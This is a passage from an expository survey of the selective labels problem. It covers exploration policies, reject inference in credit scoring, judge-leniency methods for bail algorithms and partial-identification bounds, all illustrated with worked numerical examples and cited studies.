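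With data from an exploring policy $\pi_0$, the bank can estimate the utility of any other rule $\pi$ before using it:

$$u(\pi) = E\left[\frac{W}{\pi_0(X)}\,\pi(X)\,(Y - c)\right]$$

The bank that lent to 80% of its 500 high-score applicants and 20% of its 500 low-score ones had 360 repayments and 40 defaults on its 400 high-score loans. Those loans earned $360 \times 0.3 - 40 \times 0.7 = 80$ units. Weighting by 1/0.8 gives 100 units, which is what the bank would earn by lending to all high-score applicants and nobody else. Its 100 low-score loans lost 10 units, or 50 after weighting by 1/0.2. Because it made those low-score loans, the bank can tell that lending to everyone would earn only 50 units and that it should refuse low-score applicants.

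Proposition 4 shows that a bank searching among exploring policies with this estimator can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value. The proof constructs a sequence of policies in which the $n$th policy accepts everyone the optimal rule accepts, and everyone else with probability $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the losses from the extra acceptances shrink to zero and the utility approaches the optimum. For this bank, the $n$th policy loses $50/n$ units per round. The result concerns expected values, so it doesn't give the number of loans the bank needs, which can be very large if $\pi_0$ is tiny for some applicants.

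Random acceptance also removes the bias introduced by the loan officer who knew which applicants had stable jobs. If a lottery picks 5% of the low-score applicants, the winners include people with stable and unstable jobs in their usual proportions, and the bank's estimate centers on the true 60%. The bank must record which loans came from the lottery, and the officer must not be able to overrule its picks.

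Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate, because they can confirm fraud only by investigating. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigated the claim its current model rated most likely to be fraudulent. Its estimates could stay wrong however many claims it investigated. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, its estimates appeared to converge to the truth. The researchers conjecture conditions for this convergence, so the evidence for it comes from the simulations.

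### Learning an exploring policy from data

Kilbertus and colleagues turned the weighted estimator into a learning algorithm. The bank uses a policy whose acceptance probability varies smoothly with the covariates,

$$\pi_\theta(x) = \sigma(\phi(x)^\top\theta), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features computed from $x$. In each round, the bank accepts each applicant with the probability that the current policy gives, and waits for the outcomes of those it accepted. It then changes $\theta$ in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the estimated utility:

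$$\nabla_\theta u(\pi_\theta) = E\left[\frac{W}{\pi_0(X)}\,(Y - c)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(X)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy that collected the data. With $c = 0.7$, a repayment raises the acceptance probability for similar applicants with a strength of 0.3, and a default lowers it with a strength of 0.7. The weighting makes the steps erratic when the new policy favors applicants whom the old one rarely accepted.

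This logistic policy sometimes refuses people who seem very likely to repay, which is wasteful for the bank and hard to justify to the applicant. A "semi-logistic" variant accepts everyone for whom $\phi(x)^\top\theta \geq 0$ and randomizes only among the rest.

In simulations with a single score, both kinds of policy found or came close to the best cutoff, while a logistic model with a hard cutoff got stuck. In one simulation, applicants were worth accepting in two separate score ranges. The hard cutoff settled above the gap between them, so the model never received data from the lower range.

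The researchers also used records that the news organization ProPublica had compiled on people in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk-scoring tool COMPAS had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The decision was whether to release someone, and the outcome was whether police rearrested that person within two years. The simulation ran for 200 rounds with $c = 0.6$ and drew 4,096 people with replacement from the training data in each round. All the policies started from a logistic model fitted to 500 randomly chosen cases.

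The hard cutoff did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 rounds, they were also ahead in average utility since the start, which includes the losses from exploration. Even without a fairness penalty, they had smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. But 100 rounds amount to about 410,000 decisions, far more than most courts could make before they needed to see a benefit. Kilbertus and colleagues also had to treat the dataset as ground truth, although they think it probably suffered from selective labels itself.

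### The price of exploration

Suppose the bank currently refuses all 500 low-score applicants and decides to accept 5% of them, or 25, at random. If the group repays at 60%, the bank loses 0.1 units per loan on average, or 2.5 units in total. The standard error of the estimated repayment rate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 25}$, or about 10 percentage points. If the group repays at 80% instead, the 25 loans earn 2.5 units, and lending to all 500 would earn 50 units in every round.

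Twenty-five loans are a small sample. If the bank opens lending to the whole group when at least 70% of the 25 repay, it will do so by mistake about 15% of the time when the true repayment rate is 60%. When the true rate is 80%, it will wrongly keep refusing the group about 11% of the time. Using four such rounds lowers these error rates to roughly 2% and 1%, and costs 10 units if the true rate is 60%.

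If the bank wrongly starts lending to everyone in the group, it loses 50 units in the next round, but it can use the 500 new loans to estimate the true repayment rate to within about 2 points. If it wrongly keeps refusing them, it forgoes 50 units in every round until it explores again. It therefore makes sense for the bank to keep exploring at a low rate after a discouraging first result, particularly if repayment rates may change. However, loans can take years to repay, so the bank may bear the losses long before it can use what it learned.

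*JUBILEE* (2026) simulated debt collection over nine months in populations of a million borrowers, comparing a policy that never explored with one that used an 8% exploration share. Exploration lowered the policy's score by 1.66 dollars per decision in one simulated world and 1.41 dollars in another, or about half a percent. The comparison did not measure how exploration affected the cash that the lender finally recovered.

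### Apple tasting

Computer scientists studied this tradeoff before the machine learning literature on selective labels appeared. *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) describes a learner that sees one apple at a time, accepts or rejects it, and finds out whether the apple was good only after accepting it. Accepting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes.

Their method starts with a learner designed for ordinary feedback and randomly turns some of its rejections into acceptances. Suppose that with full feedback this learner would wrongly accept at most $M_+$ apples and wrongly reject at most $M_-$. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, give the resulting bound on the expected number of mistakes over $T$ apples:

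$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

The square root comes, roughly, from balancing wasted tastes against missed good apples. If the learner tastes each apple it would have rejected with probability $p$, it wastes at most about $pT$ tastes. It also misses an average of about $1/p$ good apples for each wrong rejection it needs to discover, or $M_-/p$ in total. The sum $pT + M_-/p$ is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{TM_-}$. With $M_+ = M_- = 10$ and 10,000 apples, $p$ is about 3% and the bound is 642 mistakes, compared with 20 under full feedback. With a million apples, the bound rises to 6,335 mistakes but falls from 6.4% to 0.6% of the apples. The learner can therefore explore less often as it sees more cases.

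The original bound assumes that some rule available to the learner classifies every apple correctly. Repayment violates this assumption because two identical applicants can have different outcomes. Raman and colleagues showed that with noisy outcomes, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, provided the class of rules is simple enough.

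They also show that the number of mistakes depends heavily on prior knowledge. If exactly one variety of apple is known to be bad, the learner can accept everything until it tastes that variety, and makes one mistake. If exactly one of an unlimited number of varieties is known to be good, the learner has to keep sampling varieties that are probably bad, and its mistakes grow as $\sqrt{T}$. With full feedback, one mistake is enough in either case. Exploration therefore leads to the most mistakes where acceptable applicants are rare and hard to recognize in advance.

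Exploration doesn't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) shows that when some rule fits perfectly, a learner that makes no random choices can learn every class of rules that a randomized one can, although it may make somewhat more mistakes. Kilbertus and colleagues also note that a bank could accept every $n$th applicant. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner chooses the order in which it considers cases, as a company does when it decides which applicant to interview next. Choosing the order can greatly reduce mistakes if a perfect rule exists, but with noisy outcomes the excess mistakes can still grow roughly as the square root of the number of cases.

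These are worst-case results, and a greedy learner sometimes does well in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite a spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a simple greedy strategy beat the method of Helmbold and colleagues. How much the bank needs to explore depends on how likely its model is to be wrong about the people it rejects.

### Cheaper exploration in lending and hiring

If a bank accepts people at random from the entire rejected pool, it will lend to some who it has good reason to think will default. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose a lower bound on the score, below which the bank never lends. Between this bound and the cutoff, the bank lends with a probability that falls over time. It moves both the bound and the cutoff as it learns.

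They prove that a bank that doesn't explore overestimates the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because it sees only the upper part of each distribution. Bounded exploration removes this error in the limit and costs less than exploring at every score. But the bank still sees nothing below the lower bound, so its rule isn't an exploring policy in the sense of Kilbertus and colleagues. The proof makes up for the missing data by assuming that the scores of each kind of borrower follow a single-peaked distribution with one unknown parameter, and the estimates can be wrong if the distribution has a different shape.

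Yang and colleagues also suggest smaller trials. A bank can offer a micro-loan or a card with a low limit, and an employer can offer an internship. These trials cost less when they fail, but they also reveal less, since someone may repay a $200 loan and still default on a $20,000 one. In their analysis, full-sized trials correct the estimates faster but cost more under certain conditions.

The lender can also explore where the model is least certain. Jiang and colleagues accept an applicant if the predicted outcome plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff. The margin is large for people unlike anyone in the data and shrinks as similar people are accepted. Pacchiano and colleagues achieve a similar effect with neural networks. Their method temporarily labels the current applicants as successes, retrains the model on these labels too, and accepts those the retrained model predicts will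 succeed. Both methods direct the trials to applicants the lender can learn from. However, each applicant's acceptance probability in a given round is 0 or 1, so the lender can't use inverse propensity weighting on the resulting data as it could after a lottery.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to résumé screening for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms: one picked the applicants most likely to be hired, and the other added a bonus for applicants whose chances were more uncertain.

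| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with an uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The five-point difference between the algorithms is one measure of the loss from exploration. The exploring algorithm still did much better than the recruiters, and it gave interviews to far more people from groups the company had little data on. But the comparison was retrospective, so the algorithms could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed, and Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates by inverse propensity weighting. Unrecorded information is less of a concern here than with the loan officer, because the recruiters worked mainly from the same résumés as the researchers. "Hired" means that the applicant received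 and accepted an offer, so it partly reflects the company's own preferences. Among the small subset of hires with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores appeared to be more closely related to job performance than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

### Objections to experimenting on applicants

Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can burden people now to benefit those who come later, which may be unfair. A borrower who receives an exploratory loan and defaults is left with debt and a damaged credit record. Kilbertus and colleagues consider fully random decisions unacceptable in criminal justice, where they would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. They call for a broader discussion of even limited randomization there.

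One reply is that a fixed cutoff also imposes burdens. If the bank is wrong about low-score applicants, it refuses good borrowers year after year, and nobody learns anything from the refusals. Exploration in lending also mostly means offering people loans they asked for and can turn down. The reply is weaker for bail, because the victims of any crime committed after an exploratory release never agreed to take part. In medical testing, an exploratory examination of the arteries exposes a patient to physical risk that the doctor has no other reason to impose.

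The semi-logistic policy avoids random refusals as long as the bank can make as many loans as it likes. But if a college with 3,000 places gives 100 of them to applicants below its cutoff, it has to turn away 100 others whom it would otherwise have admitted.

Some philosophers and computer scientists consider lotteries fair in themselves. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes that randomization can be a source of fairness if fairness means that everyone deserves an equal chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that fair allocation often requires randomness, and adds that when many institutions always choose the same candidates, they can't learn about the others. Neither argument fully justifies an exploring policy, which may accept one person for certain and give another a 5% chance. Such a policy does treat people with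 the same recorded covariates equally, since each has the same chance before the draw. Accepting every twentieth applicant instead of drawing lots would not answer the objection that the bank is accepting someone in order to learn from them, and applicants who worked out the schedule could time their applications to benefit.

A lender that finds all of this too costly or too troubling has to rely on guesses about the people it rejects. In *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference*, Ding and Sykes (2026) propose a system that would select informative rejected applicants, assign them predicted outcomes and add a limited number to the training data in each round. They call this exploration, and have not yet evaluated it. It would avoid losses from bad loans, but the added outcomes would come from models rather than borrowers, so they could repeat the error the lender needs to find.

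## Inferring the outcomes of rejected applicants

A lender that won't make loans at random can still try to learn about the applicants it rejects. It can fill in their missing outcomes using a model, experts' decisions or outside statistics. If several people make the decisions, as judges in a court do, a researcher can compare the strict ones with the lenient ones. When neither approach is convincing, the lender can calculate the range of results that the missing outcomes allow. Methods that assume less about the rejected applicants tend to give less precise answers.

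### Filling in outcomes with a model

In credit scoring, reject inference refers to attempts to correct a model for the absence of rejected applicants from its training data. The crudest method labels all rejected applicants as defaulters. Hard cutoff augmentation fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels a rejected applicant as a defaulter if their predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The lender then refits the model to all applicants. Parceling assigns labels within score bands. If 20% of the borrowers in a band default, the lender might assume that 30% of the rejected applicants in that band would have defaulted, and label a random 30% of them as defaulters.

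None of these labels comes from a borrower, so they may add nothing. Logistic regression shows this exactly. Its fitted coefficients $\hat\beta$ solve

$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} \big(y_i - \sigma(x_i^\top\hat\beta)\big)\,x_i = 0$$

Suppose the lender adds every rejected applicant with a fractional label equal to the model's own prediction, $\sigma(x_i^\top\hat\beta)$. Each new term in the sum is then zero at $\hat\beta$, so refitting returns the same coefficients. If reject inference changes such a model, the change comes from rounding the predictions to 0 or 1, or from something the lender added, such as the belief that rejected applicants are riskier.

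The main problem arises when the old rule used information that the new model lacks, as with the loan officer who knew about jobs. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, give the example of a county court judgment, a British court order to pay a debt. If the lender rejects everyone who has one, it can't learn from the accepted applicants how a judgment affects repayment. A model fitted to them will treat a rejected applicant with a judgment like an otherwise similar borrower without one, and will probably underestimate the applicant's risk. Heckman's correction doesn't help if the lender followed its rule exactly, because the correction relies on unrecorded influences on acceptance that are correlated with repayment, and an exact rule leaves none.

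### Testing reject inference on people whom lenders normally reject

Testing reject inference requires knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid, which lenders usually don't know. Banasik and Crook obtained records of 12,208 applicants from a credit supplier that occasionally accepted almost everyone and absorbed the losses. They classified applicants as bad if their accounts went to debt recovery within 12 months.

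Reject inference was unnecessary at the supplier's normal cutoff. The supplier would have accepted about two thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those accepted were bad. A model fitted to this group predicted everyone's repayment as well as a model fitted to all applicants. The researchers therefore simulated stricter lenders. They built an acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. In this ranking, 89% of the top fifth were good, compared with 45% of the bottom fifth.

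A model fitted only to the top fifth correctly classified 70.2% of a test sample drawn from all five bands. A model fitted to all five bands classified 73.7% correctly, so perfect reject inference could have gained about 3.5 percentage points. Calling everyone good would have been right 66.6% of the time. Changing the first model's cutoff to match the true share of good applicants raised its accuracy to 72.6%, so most of the possible gain didn't require knowing which rejected applicants were good.

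The correction methods captured none of this. Inverse propensity weighting lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.2%. A version of Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes reached 69.8%, compared with 70.1% for the equivalent model without the correction. Using both methods together gave 56.8%, worse than accepting everybody.

The weights failed because the accepted and rejected applicants did not overlap. The simulated lender had accepted the 1,289 top-ranked people in the training data and nobody else. The researchers' model of acceptance misclassified 167 of them as likely rejections, and weighting made these 167 stand in for 5,157 people, or about 31 each. But they behaved like other accepted applicants, and 150 of them (90%) were good, compared with only 61% of the people the simulated lender rejected.

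Heckman's method had a different problem. The acceptance rule used a few covariates that the repayment model lacked, but the unexplained parts of acceptance and repayment were almost uncorrelated (about −0.03 in the top fifth), so the method had almost nothing to correct. The correlation might be much stronger when a real loan officer notices something important, so these data don't show that the method fails in the situation it was designed for.

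*Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomized trial as its test set. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. It accepted another 39,579 in the usual way and rejected 18,047. Of the borrowers accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

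Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, labels only some of the rejected applicants. It discards those least like the accepted applicants, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like them, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then scores a random portion of the rest. The method labels only those with the most extreme scores, more of them as defaulters than as good borrowers, and adds them to the training data. A stronger model, gradient-boosted trees, learns from the enlarged data. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

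The table compares several methods on the randomly approved applicants. The default rate is calculated for the applicants each model ranked safest and averaged over acceptance rates between 20% and 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
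| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Ignoring the rejected applicants worked about as well as most methods that included them, and much better than the two worst. The new method would have avoided about 18 defaults per 1,000 loans. Kozodoi and colleagues found that most of its advantage came from filtering, and that labeling all the rejected applicants would have made the model worse, because the errors in the labels outweighed the reduction in bias.

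### Estimating how well a lending model works

The same missing outcomes cause more trouble when the lender evaluates a model. Suppose a new model would accept 50 people. The old model accepted 40 of them, of whom 8 defaulted, and rejected the other 10, so their outcomes are unknown. Using only the known outcomes, the new model's default rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. But if the old model gave the other 10 a 60% risk of default, a better estimate is 8 + 6 = 14 defaults out of 50, or 28%.

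Kozodoi and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, which they call Bayesian evaluation. It adds rejected applicants to the test set and gives each a random label, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard. It then calculates the new model's performance, repeats the process with new random labels and averages the results. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

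To value these improvements, the researchers simulated loans averaging $375, with the lender recovering half of what defaulters owed. In a 2024 version of the paper, bias-aware self-learning added $2.97 of profit per loan. Using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept added $29.27, which they describe as a profit improvement of about 8%.

The 8% appears to be a return on the money lent, not a percentage increase in profit, since 29.27 dollars is about 8% of the average loan. A gain of 29.27 dollars is also hard to reconcile with the published version's maximum of 5.76 cents per dollar lent, which would be less than 22 dollars on a loan of 375 dollars. In both versions, better evaluation is worth more than reject inference. This makes sense because a lender has to know the level of the default rate to decide how many loans to make, and data on accepted applicants badly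 understate it. A model can rank applicants fairly well even if it gets the level wrong. Similarly, Banasik and Crook found that a better cutoff achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

Bayesian evaluation assumes that the old scorecard's risk estimates for rejected applicants are roughly right. In simulations, it remained more accurate than evaluation that ignored rejected applicants, even when the researchers badly distorted those estimates. In other simulations, staff overruled the scorecard using a feature unavailable to the model. Once they did so on more than about 20% of applications, Heckman's model produced better lending decisions than bias-aware self-learning. Monedo approved loans automatically, so its data can't show how the methods perform where staff often intervene. Lenders also have to keep data on the people they reject, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge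 that this raises privacy concerns.

### Using experts' decisions and outside statistics

A lender's model is never trained on the kinds of applicants the lender always rejects, but the people who reject them may have good reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied the child maltreatment hotline, proposed using such rejections as labels. They estimate the probability that call workers would investigate each referral. If the probability is below a threshold, such as 5%, they record the referral as one that would not have led to a child's placement outside the home. Every remaining kind of referral has at least a 5% chance of investigation, so overlap holds and weighting can correct for selection among them.

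De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that experts are right where they consistently make the same decision. When the hotline data were altered so that the referrals workers confidently screened out were all safe, adding labels based on this assumption corrected the model's predictions for those referrals. With the real data, overall accuracy barely changed, since workers had confidently screened out few referrals. The experiment with altered data shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but does not test how often the assumption is true.

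Shared prejudice can also make experts consistent. If every loan officer refuses applicants from one neighborhood, the method labels all of those applicants as defaulters, and none of them gets a loan that could show the label is wrong. A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated selective labels and found that combining consistent expert decisions with observed outcomes gave the best predictions in every setting except the method's failure mode. The method adds no labels where experts disagree, which offers some protection, but not against a mistake they all make.

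Asking experts for explicit guesses has the same weakness, because their judgments often helped determine which outcomes are missing. Shen and colleagues, who studied patients after cardiac arrest, therefore evaluated models separately on patients with known outcomes and on those with only expert estimates.

Outside statistics can supply information that neither the model nor the experts have. If the bank whose loan officer knew about jobs learned that 60% of all low-score applicants repay, it could calculate how many of those it rejected would have repaid. Of the 500 low-score applicants, 300 would repay. The bank had seen 80 repayments from the 100 it approved, so 220 of the 400 it rejected, or 55%, would have repaid, though it still wouldn't know which ones.

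Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used this reasoning for breast cancer. They had data on 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram and 3% of those tested received a diagnosis of breast cancer. National statistics suggested that about 2% of all the women would develop it. If $q$ is the rate among untested women, then

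$$0.02 = 0.51 \times 0.03 + 0.49\,q$$

and $q$ is about 1%. The answer is sensitive to the outside figure. If the true overall rate were 2.5%, the rate among untested women would be about 2%, twice as high.

Their full model estimates individual risks. Each woman has a risk score $r = X^\top\beta_Y + Z$, where $Z$ stands for things a doctor might notice but not record. A higher $r$ raises both her chance of cancer and her chance of a test:

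$$P(Y = 1) = \sigma(r), \qquad P(T = 1) = \sigma(\alpha r + X^\top\beta_\Delta)$$

Here $T = 1$ means she has a test, and $\beta_\Delta$ captures reasons for testing other than risk. With a continuous outcome and normally distributed unrecorded influences, a version of this model is equivalent to Heckman's. The researchers add an "expertise constraint", which sets some entries of $\beta_\Delta$ to zero, so that the corresponding features affect testing only through the risk of disease. They leave the entries for age, genetics, race and socioeconomic status free, because screening policies and unequal access to care can affect testing directly.

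Fixing one parameter $b$ helps to pin down another parameter $a$, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = E[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid b)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[a \mid b])$$

The last term can't be negative, so on average, learning the true value of $b$ doesn't increase the uncertainty about $a$. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate. But the simulations generated the data from the same model, so they don't show what happens if a constraint is false, which can make a wrong estimate more precise. Balachandar and colleagues checked the model indirectly in the Biobank data, where its risk scores predicted cancer diagnoses and its inferred testing pattern matched public health policies.

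### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Some judges release many more defendants than others, which makes it possible to evaluate an algorithm without filling in missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this called contraction. In a court that assigns cases to judges at random, a lenient judge might hear 1,000 cases and release 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to return to court. A strict judge hears another 1,000 and releases 700, of whom 90 fail to return. A researcher wants to know whether fewer defendants would fail to return if an algorithm chose which 700 to release in place of the strict judge.

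The researcher takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, ranks them by the algorithm's predicted risk, and simulates detaining the 200 with the highest risk. The outcomes of all 900 are on record, so the researcher can count how many failures to return this would have prevented. Suppose 60 of the 135 people who failed to return are among the 200.

| | Released | Failures to return |
|---|---|---|
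| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Lenient judge's releases after the algorithm detains 200 more | 700 | 75 |
| Strict judge | 700 | 90 |

At the strict judge's release rate, the algorithm has 15 fewer failures. The method works because the algorithm only adds detentions. If the researcher had instead started with the strict judge's cases and let the algorithm release 200 more people, nobody would know how those 200 would have behaved. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since the two caseloads are alike on average even in ways the files don't record.

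Chance could still explain the gap in this example. With 1,000 cases per judge, the standard error of the gap is about 12 failures. With 10,000 cases each and the same rates, the gap would be 150 failures and its standard error about 39. Contraction therefore needs many cases from the most lenient judges. It also can't evaluate a release rate higher than theirs.

It also doesn't quite measure what the algorithm would do alone. The 75 failures are those left after both the lenient judge and the algorithm have detained people. If the algorithm had chosen among all 1,000 defendants, it might have released 30 of the 100 whom the judge detained, and detained 30 others instead. Say 5 of those others had failed to return. The algorithm would then have 70 failures plus up to 30 more among the people the judge had detained, for a total between 70 and 100. The strict judge's 90 lies within that range.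 If the lenient judge saw warning signs that aren't in the files, the true figure could be near 100.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges to study bail in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Contraction alone is not enough to produce these estimates, because an algorithm that re-ranks every defendant will release some whom judges jailed, and the researchers had to predict how those people would have behaved if released.

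Better predictions may not change judges' decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomized field trial in which giving judges risk-assessment scores had little effect on detention. Contraction estimates what would happen if a court followed the algorithm, but judges can ignore the scores they are given.

### Estimating the behavior of people whom judges detained

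Differences in leniency can also help estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The lenient judge in the example released 200 more people than the strict one and had 45 more failures, so 22.5% of the additional releases failed to return, compared with 12.9% of the strict judge's releases. If the last 100 defendants also failed at 22.5%, releasing all 1,000 would lead to about 158 failures. If the rate rose again by the same amount, to about 32%, the total would be 167.

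In this method, the assignment of judges is an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects failures only by changing who gets released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this framework to work out formally what can be learned from such data, and describes contraction as a heuristic. Going from 900 releases to 1,000 requires extrapolation, but less than a researcher would need with only the strict judge's data.

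Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the quasi-random assignment of judges in New York City to measure discrimination. A difference in release rates between white and Black defendants could reflect discrimination, or a difference in how many would miss court or commit another offense if released. To separate these, the researchers used the differences between judges to estimate the rate of misconduct each group would have if judges released everyone.

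Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) then applied the approach to algorithms in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They call an algorithm discriminatory if it treats white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently. This can happen even if the algorithm never uses race. For example, if police arrest Black residents more readily, Black defendants who would return to court will have more prior arrests on average than white defendants who would return. An algorithm that penalizes prior arrests then gives these Black defendants higher risk scores.

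Removing this difference requires knowing the average number of prior arrests among all defendants who would return if released, including those whom judges detained. The researchers used judge assignment to estimate such averages, then adjusted the algorithm's inputs to remove the gaps. In the New York data, their algorithms eliminated discrimination in this sense. They also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Fairness and accuracy improved together partly because the conventional algorithm had learned only from defendants whom judges released.

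These results depend on how far the estimates extrapolate beyond the judges' actual behavior. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses the New York data to study a more modest change, a quota under which the strictest 90% of judges would match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Kentucky made a somewhat similar change in 2011, when it made release without money bail the default but let judges override it. The New York data already include outcomes at the quota's release rate, because the most lenient judges release defendants at that rate. No judge releases everyone, so an estimate of what would happen if they did would depend more on the curve a researcher fits. The paper compares three such curves with a method that doesn't assume one.

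Judges can also violate the instrumental variable assumption by affecting behavior after release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that a defendant who pays bail has a financial incentive to return to court. Suppose the strict judge often sets bail and the lenient judge releases people without it. Some of the strict judge's defendants will return to get their money back, and a researcher who overlooks this will conclude that the strict judge is better at choosing whom to release. The problem affects contraction too, because it evaluates the algorithm on defendants released on the lenient judge's terms.

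All these methods need decision makers who differ in leniency and receive similar cases. A bank that puts every application through one automated scorecard has no such variation.

### Calculating bounds

A lender without comparable decision makers can still ask what its data rule out. Take 1,000 applicants with identical recorded covariates. The lender accepted 600, of whom 480 repaid, and rejected 400. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate for all 1,000 is 48%. If all of them would have, it is 88%. In general,

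$$P(Y = 1, W = 1) \;\leq\; P(Y = 1) \;\leq\; P(Y = 1, W = 1) + P(W = 0)$$

These bounds hold however the lender chose the 600. They are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. The distance between them equals the rejection rate, here 40 percentage points, so adding more applicants under the same rule won't bring them closer.

Assumptions can narrow the range of possible overall repayment rates. If the rejected applicants would repay at a rate between 40% and 80%, they would add between 160 and 320 repayments, and the overall rate would be between 64% and 80%. The upper limit for the rejected applicants is the accepted applicants' own repayment rate, so it assumes that the lender's choices were no worse than random. The lower limit needs another source, perhaps another lender's experience with similar people. If the rejected applicants would in fact repay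 at 30%, the true overall rate is 60%, which is outside the narrower range.

Even the narrower range may not be enough to decide whether to lend to the rejected applicants. A lender that breaks even at a 70% repayment rate would lose 120 units by accepting all 400 if they repaid at 40%, and gain 40 units if they repaid at 80%. The lender has to find out how much unrecorded differences lower the rejected applicants' repayment rate. Accepted applicants repay at 80%, so lending to the rejected ones is profitable only if the reduction is less than 10 points.

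This kind of calculation is called sensitivity analysis. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) applies it to algorithms that recommend whether a judge should set bail. The paper introduces a hypothetical unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's chance of missing court. A researcher can vary the strength of these effects and see how much the algorithm's estimated results change. The researcher can't learn the true strength from the data, but a conclusion is more credible if only a very strong hidden factor would overturn it.

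Comparing judges who receive similar cases can narrow the bounds without an assumption about the people they detain. The lenient judge's cases imply that between 13.5% and 23.5% of all defendants would fail to return if released. The strict judge's cases imply a range of 9% to 39%, which is too wide to narrow the first. But if a third judge released 850 of 1,000 defendants and 150 of those released failed to return, then at least 15% of all defendants would fail if released, and the range shrinks to between 15% and 23.5%. This method requires random assignment of cases and caseloads large enough that chance differences between them don't matter.

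Even when the bounds on two algorithms' performance are wide, it can be certain which one performs better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this idea for fairness and accuracy. It considers the error rate for each of two groups and the gap between the groups on a measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other algorithm is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Whether an algorithm is on the frontier matters legally in the United States, where a hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

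Two algorithms can be compared without the missing outcomes if they make the same decision about everyone whose outcome is missing. Suppose that, in each of two groups, an algorithm would reject 50 applicants of type A and accept 50 of type B. An earlier lender accepted all of these people, so their outcomes are on record. In each group, 40 of the As and 20 of the Bs repaid. The algorithm therefore makes 70 errors per group, because it rejects 40 people who would repay and accepts 30 who wouldn't. If it accepted the As and rejected the Bs instead, it would make 30. It would still accept the same number of people in each group and make the same decision about everyone whose outcome is missing, so the new algorithm is better whatever those people would have done.

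The conclusion can still hold when some outcomes are missing for people whose decisions change. If each group had 10 more As and 10 more Bs, all without outcomes, the worst case for the swap would be that all 10 As would default and all 10 Bs would repay. The old algorithm would then make 70 errors and the new one 50.

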